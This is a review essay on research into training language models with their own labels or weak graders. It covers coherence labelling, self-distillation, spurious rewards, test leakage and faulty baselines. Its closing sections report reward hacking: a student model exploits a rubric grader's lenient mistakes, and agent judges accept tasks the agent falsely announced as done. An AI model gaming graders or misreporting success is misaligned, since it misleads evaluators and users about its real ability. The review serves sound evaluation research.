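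This research is somewhat more informative about how a student might improve on its own labels, but some of the mechanisms apply to self-grading better than others. In Li and Cai's equations, a student whose labels come from a model of exactly its own kind can reproduce them perfectly, so it ends up with its labeller's error and gains nothing. Any improvement from self-grading has to come from somewhere else. Votes and verdicts can be more accurate than the student's single answers, and random errors in them can average out. Zeinalpour and Najafi's result suggests that having too few labels to copy everything might also help. A student could also learn from questions it labels correctly for an easy reason, as with the faces and tails, and apply what it learns to questions it used to get wrong.

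### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested directly how far a model can get with labels it gives itself. Their method, internal coherence maximization, labels a whole set of examples so that the labels fit together. (Qiu and colleagues' theory of coherence deals with methods of this kind.) The examples are claims that a model has to mark true or false, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". Each set of labels gets a score:

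score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

The first term is high when the model can easily predict each label from the others. A set labeled entirely "true" would also score high on it, so the second term counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labeled "true". The constant α balances the two terms.

One of the paper's illustrations has four claims: honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on tests, and the opposite of each. Avoiding contradictions means a claim and its opposite cannot both be labelled true, but it would still allow labels that favour lying and cheating. The first term favours labels that endorse honesty and correct code, because they match what the model learned about "harmless" in pretraining.

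The program searches for a high-scoring set of labels, starting with about eight random ones. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the model's most likely label given the labels so far, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps any change that raises the score. To avoid getting stuck on an early mistake, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. It can return to an example, so later labels can correct earlier ones. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

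Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with the same models trained on other labels. All figures are percentage accuracy on new examples. The first three tasks are checking solutions to school mathematics problems, telling true claims from common misconceptions, and choosing the better of two assistant responses. The last is guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote.

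| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Better response (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Blog author | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The reference labels are the true answers except on Alpaca, where they are the judgments of human annotators. The model's own labels beat those judgments by 2.5 points, probably in part because each human training label came from one person, whereas the test labels came from a vote of four people and were presumably more reliable. On the blog task, the researchers estimated human accuracy at only 60 per cent, so the student was clearly better than people on that task.

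These results were so good that Wen and colleagues suspected true labels had accidentally leaked into the training. They repeated the experiment with a copy of the data that had no labels, and one of them reproduced the findings on another model with separate code.

The comparison with GPT-4o is among the best evidence for claim (b), because the student and the training stay the same and only the labels change. But the models also produced their labels in different ways. GPT-4o judged each example separately, with a vote over ten samples, while the Llama models' labels came from a long search over the whole set. The nine-point lead on TruthfulQA may therefore come from the search rather than from which model did the labelling. Running a similar search with GPT-4o would be a fairer test.

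In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues flipped some true labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as the model's own labels. The Llama models did much better with their own labels than with this set, which is surprising if random errors are harmless. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model's own labels agree better with its understanding of the task, so it can learn a clear rule from them even where they are wrong. They showed the labelled examples in the prompt, so the result may not hold equally for fine-tuning.

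The same approach worked in a more realistic setting. Wen and colleagues had the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4 label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant. According to a reward model based on Claude Opus 4, the assistant was on average as good as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and coding.

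### What coherence can't find

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make the method fail. They declared that any poem that mentions the sun is better than one that does not, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The labels were no better than guesses because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. The method can only bring out a concept already prominent in the model. Its results also depend on model size. On TruthfulQA, it did somewhat worse than true labels with an 8-billion-parameter model and roughly matched them with a 70-billion-parameter one.

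A harder problem arises when a model represents several prominent concepts and its labels follow the wrong one. For example, labels that track whether a claim sounds confident could be as consistent with one another as labels that track whether it is true. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests this on datasets with a conspicuous feature unrelated to truth. All the prompting and probing methods in the study did worse because of it. Some also did worse when the training set had many more examples of one kind than another, and many were overconfident on questions of value that have no factual answer. Combining several predictors helped with some of the misleading features but did not solve the problem. The paper concludes that earlier tests may have been too optimistic because they used unusually clean datasets. The four tasks in the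 table above are also fairly clean.

### A copy with extra context

On-policy self-distillation is another way to give a student something better than its own answers to learn from. The student writes an answer, and a copy of the model reads that answer along with extra material, such as a worked solution or the error message from a failed program. At each position in the answer, this "self-teacher" assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the update moves the student's probabilities towards these. If a program crashed because a loop ran one step too far, the self-teacher can assign the faulty line a lower probability even if the answer was never scored. After training, the student answers without the extra material.

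The self-teacher's advantage is easy to measure before training. He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, did so on programming problems with six kinds of context, from no extra material at all to another attempt's solution with feedback from running the code. For Qwen3-8B, the initial gap between self-teacher and student closely predicted how much the student would improve over 50 updates:

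improvement = 1.49 × initial gap − 0.003

The line accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation between contexts (R² = 0.949). A self-teacher that starts 10 points ahead would produce a gain of about 14.6 points. The law serves much the same purpose as the generation-verification gap does for self-grading, since both are used to estimate from the untrained model what training can achieve.

Six points are weak evidence for a general law. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gave an even closer fit, with an R² of 0.996, but the reported p-value of 0.043 suggests that the fit used only three points. Its slope was 0.66, so the relationship may well be linear in each case, but the slope differs from model to model. Across four sizes of Qwen3, with one kind of context, the slope was again about 1.5.

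A slope above 1 doesn't mean that students overtake their self-teachers, because He and colleagues measured the initial gap and the improvement with different sampling settings. The self-teacher also improves during training, since its parameters slowly follow the student's. In their training curves, the student approaches the self-teacher's level.

*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared giving the self-teacher a full solution, the final answer alone, or more abstract hints, such as the name of a strategy or the type of problem. The richest context wasn't always the best, and the best choice depended on the task and the size of the student. How far the self-teacher's probabilities initially differed from the student's did not predict which context would work best, so a self-teacher can disagree strongly with the student without being more useful to it.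 This doesn't contradict the law of He and colleagues, which uses the difference in accuracy.

### Outside information or a change in behaviour

A worked solution is outside information, so the natural explanation for these gains is that its content reaches the student. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the self-teacher the solution to a different problem, with a note that it was neither a solution nor a hint for the current one. The table shows the percentage of correct single attempts on three sets of competition problems.

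| Student | Self-teacher's context | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained student | 23.2 | 21.1 | 11.7 |
| | Solution to the same problem | 30.8 | 23.1 | 15.4 |
| | Solution to another problem | 31.5 | 30.6 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained student | 28.5 | 21.0 | 11.8 |
| | Solution to the same problem | 45.0 | 32.2 | 16.2 |
| | Solution to another problem | 55.8 | 42.9 | 25.6 |

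The wrong solution worked at least as well as the right one, and much better for the larger student. Most of the benefit must therefore come from how a worked solution changes the self-teacher's behaviour, for instance by making it reason in more explicit steps. Not every context has this effect, as accuracy fell and many answers repeated endlessly when physics problems replaced the mathematical examples.

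Some of the gains probably also come from ability that the models already had. Ichihara and colleagues trained and tested these students with Qwen3's "thinking" mode switched off, and the 8B student's answers became longer with training. Training may therefore have restored some of the long reasoning that this setting suppresses. On AIME 2024, the trained student scored 55.8 per cent with single attempts, compared with 41.7 per cent for a vote among twelve attempts by the untrained model. The student also solved more problems at least once in twelve attempts. This looks like more than sharpening, but only in comparison with a model whose longer reasoning was switched off.

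The evidence suggests that training on its own samples does not improve a model without extra context. The line that He and colleagues fitted passes almost exactly through zero, so a self-teacher with no advantage should produce no improvement. In a control experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, Qwen3-4B fell from 23.2 to 1.2 per cent on AIME 2024 when its self-teacher saw only the problem. This drop is odd, because two identical models with the same input should agree, leaving the student nothing to learn. Some small difference in how the program handled the two copies may have built up during training. When the self-teacher also saw the correct final answer, but no working, the student scored 18.7 per cent, still below its starting point.

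*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) studied the role of the samples more systematically, in 1,200 training runs. The student wrote the answers in half of the runs, and the self-teacher, which could see the reference solution, wrote them in the other half. Who wrote the answers made little difference on ordinary tasks, such as chemistry questions, but mattered much more on tasks that contradict what the model has learned. One such task rotated the compass, so that "one cell down" meant one cell to the left. The untrained models solved less than 2 per cent of these problems. Their own answers were nearly all wrong in the same way, and they learned much more from the self-teacher's answers.

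The models usually learned the new task best from ordinary fine-tuning on the reference solutions, but this did more damage to their general abilities. Self-distillation was the better compromise in most cases. Changing the source of the answers made almost no difference to how much the models forgot, so sampling from the student does not explain this advantage.

### Students that pass a stronger version of themselves

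*A Stronger Teacher Within* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports students that overtake a teacher made from the same model. The teacher's advantage comes from extra computation and further training rather than extra context. In these mixture-of-experts models, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each word-piece. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer.

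Switching on all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model at once makes it worse, because they have never all been active together. Chen and colleagues trained the expanded model to imitate the original until it had recovered, then improved it further with reinforcement learning on problems with known answers or tests. They then used it to teach the original model, which still ran only its usual few experts.

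The next table compares this teacher with two students by their average score on several mathematics benchmarks. One student learned by plain distillation, which aims to match the teacher's probabilities, and the other by a variant called reward extrapolation.

| Model | Teacher | Student, plain distillation | Student, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 17.3 | 16.1 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.3 | 34.5 | 36.2 |
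| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.2 | 56.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.7 | 57.5 | 59.8 |

Students trained with plain distillation all scored below their teachers, while those trained with extrapolation all scored higher, although the lead on Qwen3-30B-A3B was only 0.1 points. On programming tasks, extrapolation produced a student better than its teacher in three of four cases, and plain distillation again produced none.

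The reason is in the training target. Extrapolation compares the teacher with the original model and aims a quarter further in the same direction:

target probability ∝ original × (teacher ÷ original)^1.25

If the original model gives an answer a probability of 0.40 and the teacher gives it 0.60, the student's target is about 0.65, which exaggerates what the teacher learned. This helps when the teacher's changes were mostly improvements that had not yet gone far enough, but it would exaggerate the teacher's mistakes too. The outside information comes from the answer keys and tests used to train the teacher, which make its changes likely to be improvements.

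Chen and colleagues also kept the student and the extrapolation method fixed and changed only the teacher. The Qwen student's mathematics average was 59.8 with the stronger teacher and 53.1 with a weaker one, the original model after reinforcement learning with its usual number of experts. The other three students also did better with the stronger teacher. A student's score can therefore depend heavily on the quality of its teacher even when the student outscores that teacher.

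## Leaked test questions and badly measured baselines

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) raised one model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21 points with rewards assigned at random. That is a reason to doubt that a higher score shows a student has improved, even when answers are graded against a key, which length and style don't sway.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

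The student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model used in much of the research on training without labels. Shao and colleagues (a different group from the one that wrote *DeepSeekMath-V2*) trained it with GRPO on competition problems, changing only the reward. It scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
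| Matching the untrained student's majority vote | 27.1 |
| Matching a majority vote known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting anything in a LaTeX answer box | 13.8 |

The coin-toss result is the hardest to explain, because GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group, so random rewards should lower the probability of right answers as often as they raise it.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained from every reward that wasn't random, but Llama and OLMo models usually stayed about the same or got worse with random or wrong rewards. The majority-vote method of Zuo and colleagues also often failed outside the Qwen family, although they had reported gains for Llama. Shao and colleagues used the published settings without tuning them for each model, which may explain the disagreement.

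The gains also depended on the age of the test. On AIME 2024, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points, while the answer key added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study, the rewards other than the answer key changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Finishing the question from memory

One possible explanation is that Qwen's training data included the older tests. Pretraining text comes largely from the web, where benchmark questions often appear next to their solutions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this by giving models the beginning of a question and letting them continue. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B produced the rest of the question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then the correct answer, 7.

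The table shows the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word after seeing the first 60 per cent of each one.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

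A model probably could not do this for more than half of MATH-500 without having been trained on the questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered four of the 30 AIME 2024 questions correctly when given the full text, and four when given only the first 40 per cent of each question.

Wu and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the MATH-500 questions when given only the first 60 per cent of the text, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 2.4 per cent. This version of Llama is a weak comparison because it got only 1.6 per cent right with the full questions. The instruction-trained version, a fairer comparison, scored 43.6 per cent with full questions and 15.0 per cent with partial ones, so some MATH-500 questions can be guessed from a fragment. Qwen's score still fell much less, from 72.2 per cent with full questions to 53.6 per cent with partial ones.

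A low completion rate doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the test questions. Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0 per cent of the MATH-500 questions, but the post-trained Qwen3-8B completed only 5.8 per cent. Post-training probably taught it to respond to a fragment instead of continuing it, and it may have memorised the questions just as well as the base model.

### Arithmetic that no website had published

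Wu and colleagues next wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and kept 300 for testing. The answers are long decimals that a student would almost never match exactly, so the reward gave credit for being close:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

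Here a is the student's answer and b is the correct one. If b is 200, an answer of 200.1 earns about 0.95 and an answer of 201 earns about 0.50.

With correct rewards, the student improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, or rewards for matching a wrong majority vote, it stayed about level or made small, unstable gains. Those gains faded when the problems grew from five steps to ten. Inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, quickly ruined its performance.

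Wu and colleagues conclude that the random-reward gains come from leaked questions, not from Qwen's general strength at mathematics. Leakage is a plausible explanation for the gains on MATH-500. Ruling out general strength is less secure, because the new problems are also a different kind of problem. A student can improve on word problems by choosing a better approach or stating its answer properly, but those changes help less with a ten-step calculation that has a decimal answer.

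### A useful habit made more frequent

Shao and colleagues favour another explanation, that training makes an existing habit more common. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its MATH-500 answers. Nothing ran the code, so the model wrote the output itself. Even so, answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for answers without it. After training with random or wrong rewards, more than 90 per cent of answers contained code. Across all the rewards, 58 per cent of the average improvement came from questions on which the model had switched from prose to code.

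They then changed the habit directly by making the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2. Rewarding answers for using the answer box no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B when answers also had to avoid Python to earn the reward. But rewarding wrong answers that contained no Python still produced the usual gain on MATH-500, so code can't be the only useful habit.

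Random rewards could strengthen a habit because GRPO caps how much each update can change a word-piece's probability, at 20 per cent in these runs. A word-piece with a probability of 0.02 reaches the cap at 0.024, but one at 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so the cap never stops it from rising. This creates a small net push towards whatever the student already tends to write. Without the cap, random rewards brought no reliable gain, though some runs still improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw a similar bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions, where GRPO drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start.

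*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, the 2025 paper argues that the cap's effect is too small to carry a signal, and it reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. It also argues that its training problems do not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's training data. That doesn't address Wu and colleagues' concern about leaked test questions, and the paper accepts that there is evidence of contamination in MATH-500.

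### Telling memory from habit

The two explanations can both be true, and some of the evidence fits either. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in a familiar question change, which it could not do by recalling a memorised answer. But the model stops using code when the same question is set in a different story, so its use of code seems to depend on familiar wording.

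Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the network. They copied internal signals from a student trained with spurious rewards into the untrained model, one layer at a time. This restored many of the newly correct answers for layers up to about the twentieth, but far fewer after that. Llama showed no such pattern. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers, they could also raise or lower the score on tests they considered contaminated.

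This is good evidence that the new answers depend on a specific part of the network, but weaker evidence that they are memorised. Yan and colleagues treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, including any that the student solved by switching to a better method. They also used Minerva Math as a contaminated test because scores on it shifted so much, but in Wu and colleagues' test Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of its questions. On LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues used as their clean test, the student improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They suggest that it had simply learned to present its answers better.

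Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested random rewards on newly generated word problems, using saved versions of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its original training. A version from the end of the main pretraining stage started at 2.5 per cent. Correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. A slightly later version, which had begun a second stage with more specialised text, started at 13.5 per cent and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Memorised answers can't explain this gain, because the problems were new.

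In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random strings but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The student's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 per cent to 68.5 per cent in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, no run exceeded 23 per cent. The strings contained no problem to solve, so the student must have been learning something more general about how to respond to a mathematics question.

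The effect is erratic. The average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve versions from the second training stage, and exceeded 10 points in only three. The 26.8-point average came mostly from four of eight runs. Still, the result means a gain from random rewards does not prove a leak. Qwen's older mathematics tests clearly did leak, but nobody has measured how much of its 21-point gain came from memory and how much from habit. *Checking the Checkers* also treats the question as open.

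### A starting score that moves by 25 points

Both explanations assume that the size of the gain is correct, but the gain depends on the score before training. A base model can lose marks because it reaches the output limit or puts its answer in the wrong place. If training fixes only these problems, the higher score looks like better reasoning.

All the scores in the table are for the same untrained model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same 500 questions. In a 2025 essay on reinforcement-learning claims, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu take their reference score from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which re-evaluated models under common conditions. Two of the other scores come from papers on the training methods SimpleRL-Zoo and Absolute Zero.

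| Source or setting | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | 46.7 |
| Shao and colleagues, default prompt | 49.4 |
| Wu and colleagues, with the chat template | 50.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.6 |
| *A Sober Look* | 64.3 |
| Absolute Zero | 64.8 |
| Wu and colleagues, without the chat template | 72.2 |

A chat template is standard formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. Using one lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model not trained in conversation, by more than 20 points. It changed the instruction-trained version's score by only 1.4 points. Shao and colleagues reported that the base model is so sensitive to its prompt that even irrelevant placeholder text could raise its score. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports an improvement of 19.4 points from one such prompt.

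The student trained on random rewards scored about 70.8, slightly below the untrained model's score when Wu and colleagues left out the template. They conclude that the apparent gains came largely from adapting to the template.

Chandak and colleagues examined seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. They found that most of the papers reported starting scores well below figures published elsewhere, and that in several, the trained student scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly. If *Spurious Rewards* had used 64.3 as its starting score, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21.4 to 6.5 points, and the gain from the answer key from 29.1 to 14.2. The student rewarded for using the answer box would finish about a point below where it began.

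Those subtractions assume that a better test setup would help only the untrained model. A commenter on the forum version, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, objected that a better setup might add 15 points to scores both before and after training. Chandak and colleagues agreed that both models should be re-run under the same conditions, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released the trained models. Their essay shows that the reported gains are unreliable, but does not establish the true gains.

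### Scoring the same answers twice

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, avoided this problem by using publicly available trained models. When asked for a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained version also chose B but put the letter in a LaTeX box. A scoring program that reads only boxes marks the first answer wrong and the second right. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, such a program measured a gain of 30.6 points from training. When Lyu scored the same outputs with a program that also reads answers stated in the text, the gain was 9.8 points.

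Lyu then looked at four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with scoring programs copied from public code, but only 4.0 points with the more flexible program. Lyu attributes 82 per cent of the larger gain to format (95 per cent interval 77 to 87). The estimate was 77 per cent when language models independently read the responses. Format still inflated the gain when the prompt included an instruction to put the answer in a box.

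Lyu's result counts mainly against claims that training on mathematics improves a small model's performance on other tasks. On ordinary mathematics problems, where both models already boxed nearly every answer, the box-reading programs showed almost no false gain. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. Lyu also chose to use some of the scoring programs on tests their developers had not intended them for, and did not try to reproduce any published score.

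### Thirty questions

Even a well-measured score is uncertain when the test is short. AIME has 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 points. For a model that gets 20 per cent of them right with one attempt at each, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 30), or about 7 points. For one that gets 70 per cent right on MATH-500, the standard error is about 2 points, roughly the same size as the answer key's 2-point lead over the majority vote in *Spurious Rewards*.

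Wu and colleagues' measurements show how easily a short test can mislead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 13.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and 16.7 per cent on AIME 2025 when it always chose its most likely next word-piece, but it averaged 18.3 and 6.9 per cent over 16 random attempts. Which test looks easier for the model therefore depends on how its answers are generated. Averaging reduces the luck in individual attempts, but 30 questions still don't represent mathematics as a whole.

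*A Sober Look* reports that many recent conclusions about reasoning did not hold up under careful re-evaluation, partly because scores changed with the random seed, the prompt and even the hardware. Scores also vary between training runs. In Mao and colleagues' eight runs with the same OLMo version and random rewards, half the students ended between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent, so a paper that reported only one run could have reached very different conclusions depending on the run.

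### Practising on the same benchmark

Training on other questions from the same benchmark, as Ye and colleagues did with HealthBench, is usually legitimate and is not a leak. But the resulting score supports a narrower conclusion than the same score from a model without such training.

It can be hard to distinguish legitimate practice from leakage when the training questions closely resemble the test questions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that Qwen's developers acknowledged possible contamination in MATH because its training and test questions are so similar. A student that has trained on one problem may need only to change the numbers to solve a similar one in the test.

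Zuo and colleagues openly train on the test questions, without their answers. This fairly measures how well a model can adapt to a fixed set of questions, but it doesn't show how the model would do on new ones. If the model memorised the answers during pretraining, its majority votes may reproduce them, which would make voting look better than it is.

### Which self-grading results are affected

Leaked questions and badly measured baselines cast the most doubt on results from training Qwen2.5-Math without labels and testing it on MATH-500, AMC or AIME 2024. Part of the gain Zuo and colleagues reported on MATH-500 disappears if the fair starting score is 64 or 72. Their student's final score of 83.4 is still well above both, so the way the questions were presented probably doesn't explain it alone, but memorized test questions might.

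Leaked test questions can create a false case of claim (a), that the student outscores a larger model, if they were in the student's training data but not the larger model's. They affect claim (b), that self-grading trains a better student than a stronger grader would, less directly. That comparison uses two copies of one student, which have memorised the same answers, so a leak favours neither. But if almost any reward is enough to bring out a memorised answer, good and bad graders will produce similar scores. A near-tie between self-grading and an answer key on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that the student grades well.

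Leaked questions cast less doubt on other findings. Students that trained for a long time on their own votes collapsed despite any help from leaks. Memorised answers are also unlikely to explain success at Countdown, where almost any set of numbers makes a new puzzle. In Yue and Vance's experiments with short factual questions, the task was to remember answers from pretraining. The HealthBench and AppWorld comparisons use none of the tests that Wu and colleagues found to be contaminated, although nobody in these audits checked either benchmark for leaks.

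It is harder to tell whether leaked answers explain the result of Wen and colleagues, whose models labelled examples so that the labels fit together. Their check with unlabelled data ruled out a leak in their own program, but Llama may still have seen the answers to GSM8K or TruthfulQA in pretraining. The audits discussed here did not test Llama on either benchmark.

Differences between graders are much easier to see on newly generated problems. On MATH-500, rewards from the answer key beat random rewards by less than 8 points. On new word problems, using OLMo-2 from the end of its main pretraining stage, the difference was about 75 points.

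## When another model scores the test

Answer keys can leak, but they don't accept a wrong answer because it is long or well written. Many of the best-known self-grading results come from tests that have no key, where a language model decides which answers are good enough. Suppose a student answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, and the test judge accepts every right answer and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Then

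score = a + (1 − a) × f

With *a* fixed at 0.5, raising *f* from 0.2 to 0.5 lifts the student's score from 0.60 to 0.75, even though it answers no more questions correctly. A rival that is right 60 per cent of the time, and whose errors pass 20 per cent of the time, scores 0.68, which is lower than the less accurate student's 0.75.

If we know *f*, the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, we can recover the true accuracy with a = (score − f) ÷ (1 − f). But *f* depends on the model being judged as well as on the judge. Some models make mistakes that are easier to spot, and training can make a student's mistakes harder to spot. A correction measured on the untrained student may then be too small for the trained one.

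Real judges also reject some right answers, but where researchers have counted both errors, accepting wrong answers is often more common. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 recorded attempts by software agents to complete tasks on computers and phones. People had labelled every attempt, 57 per cent of them as failures. The judges accepted failed attempts far more often than they rejected successful ones, typically when the agent had announced that the task was done. On 284 hard cases, the best judge was right less than 70 per cent of the time and the average judge 52 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

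### Longer answers

Answer length is one of the easiest influences on a judge to see. In the self-rewarding experiment of Yuan and colleagues, the student's win rate on AlpacaEval roughly doubled while its average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. The student beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 by nearly five points. AlpacaEval's developers later added a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. This correction raised the score of that GPT-4 version from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent, so its short answers had apparently reduced its score by about half. The student's uncorrected win is therefore poor evidence that it was the better model.

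Scores and length can rise together because a better answer may need more room. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, varied length directly by asking two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. An automated grader then marked the answers against physicians' rubrics. Scores rose by 0.058, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every additional 1,000 characters. The models weren't trained between the concise and detailed answers, so scores can rise this way without any new ability. Some of the extra points were surely deserved, though, because asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length.

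HealthBench has a length adjustment that puts a similar price on extra text:

adjusted score = s − c × (ℓ − 2,000)

Here *s* is the raw score between 0 and 1, *ℓ* is the average answer length in characters, and *c* is 7.84 × 10⁻⁵ for the Hard set. The penalty for an extra 1,000 characters is 0.078.

In an invented example, model A scores 0.50 with answers of 4,500 characters, and model B scores 0.42 with answers of 2,200. Model A loses 7.84 × 10⁻⁵ × 2,500, or 0.196, and ends at 0.304. Model B loses 0.016 and ends at 0.404. The penalty turns A's 8-point lead into a 10-point lead for B. A student like the one in Ye and colleagues, whose answers grew until they hit the length limit, could lose a lot under this formula.

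The adjustment is crude. It penalizes a necessary warning as much as a repeated paragraph, and a rate estimated from some models may not suit others. It also doesn't always matter. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted the scores of ten models using their own rate, the ranking stayed the same on cases built from real laboratory reports and changed only slightly on simpler ones. The adjustment matters most when one model writes much more than another, as a trained student often does compared with the same model before training.

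### Gaming a rubric

Training rewards any answer the grader accepts, even by mistake. This remains true with a rubric, though a rubric should make length alone less persuasive because the grader has to check specific points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracked the grader's mistakes while a student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. The grader was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate gpt-oss-120b in others. A panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the grader's verdicts.

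Every 25 updates, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to accept and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. On the medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent over the run with GPT-4o-mini as grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with gpt-oss-120b. Students with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise under GPT-4o-mini as the 7-billion-parameter one, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

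The difference also appeared on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. Both medical student models started at 0.214. The one trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 updates, then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.316. GPT-4o-mini's own scores rose almost to the end, so they did not reveal the decline.

In 36 per cent of the mistakes, the grader gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. In 35 per cent, it credited something the answer only implied, or a recommendation without the required reason. In the rest, it credited an answer that was on the right topic but did not make the right claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions. If different graders make the same kinds of error, answers that exploit one may well earn undeserved credit from another.

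Even with more accurate checking, a rubric can omit things that matter. To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the student trained under gpt-oss-120b, once with the rubric and once without it. The table counts the HealthBench comparisons in which both methods produced a winner.

| | Without rubric, original model wins | Without rubric, trained model wins |
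|---|---|---|
| With rubric, original model wins | 170 | 61 |
| With rubric, trained model wins | 237 | 250 |

In 237 of the 718 comparisons, or 33 per cent, the trained model won with the rubric and the original model won without it. The reverse happened in 61. Overall, the trained model won 68 per cent of the comparisons with the rubric and 43 per cent without it. Disagreement was much more common on the medical rubrics used for training, where the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it in 304 of 432 comparisons.

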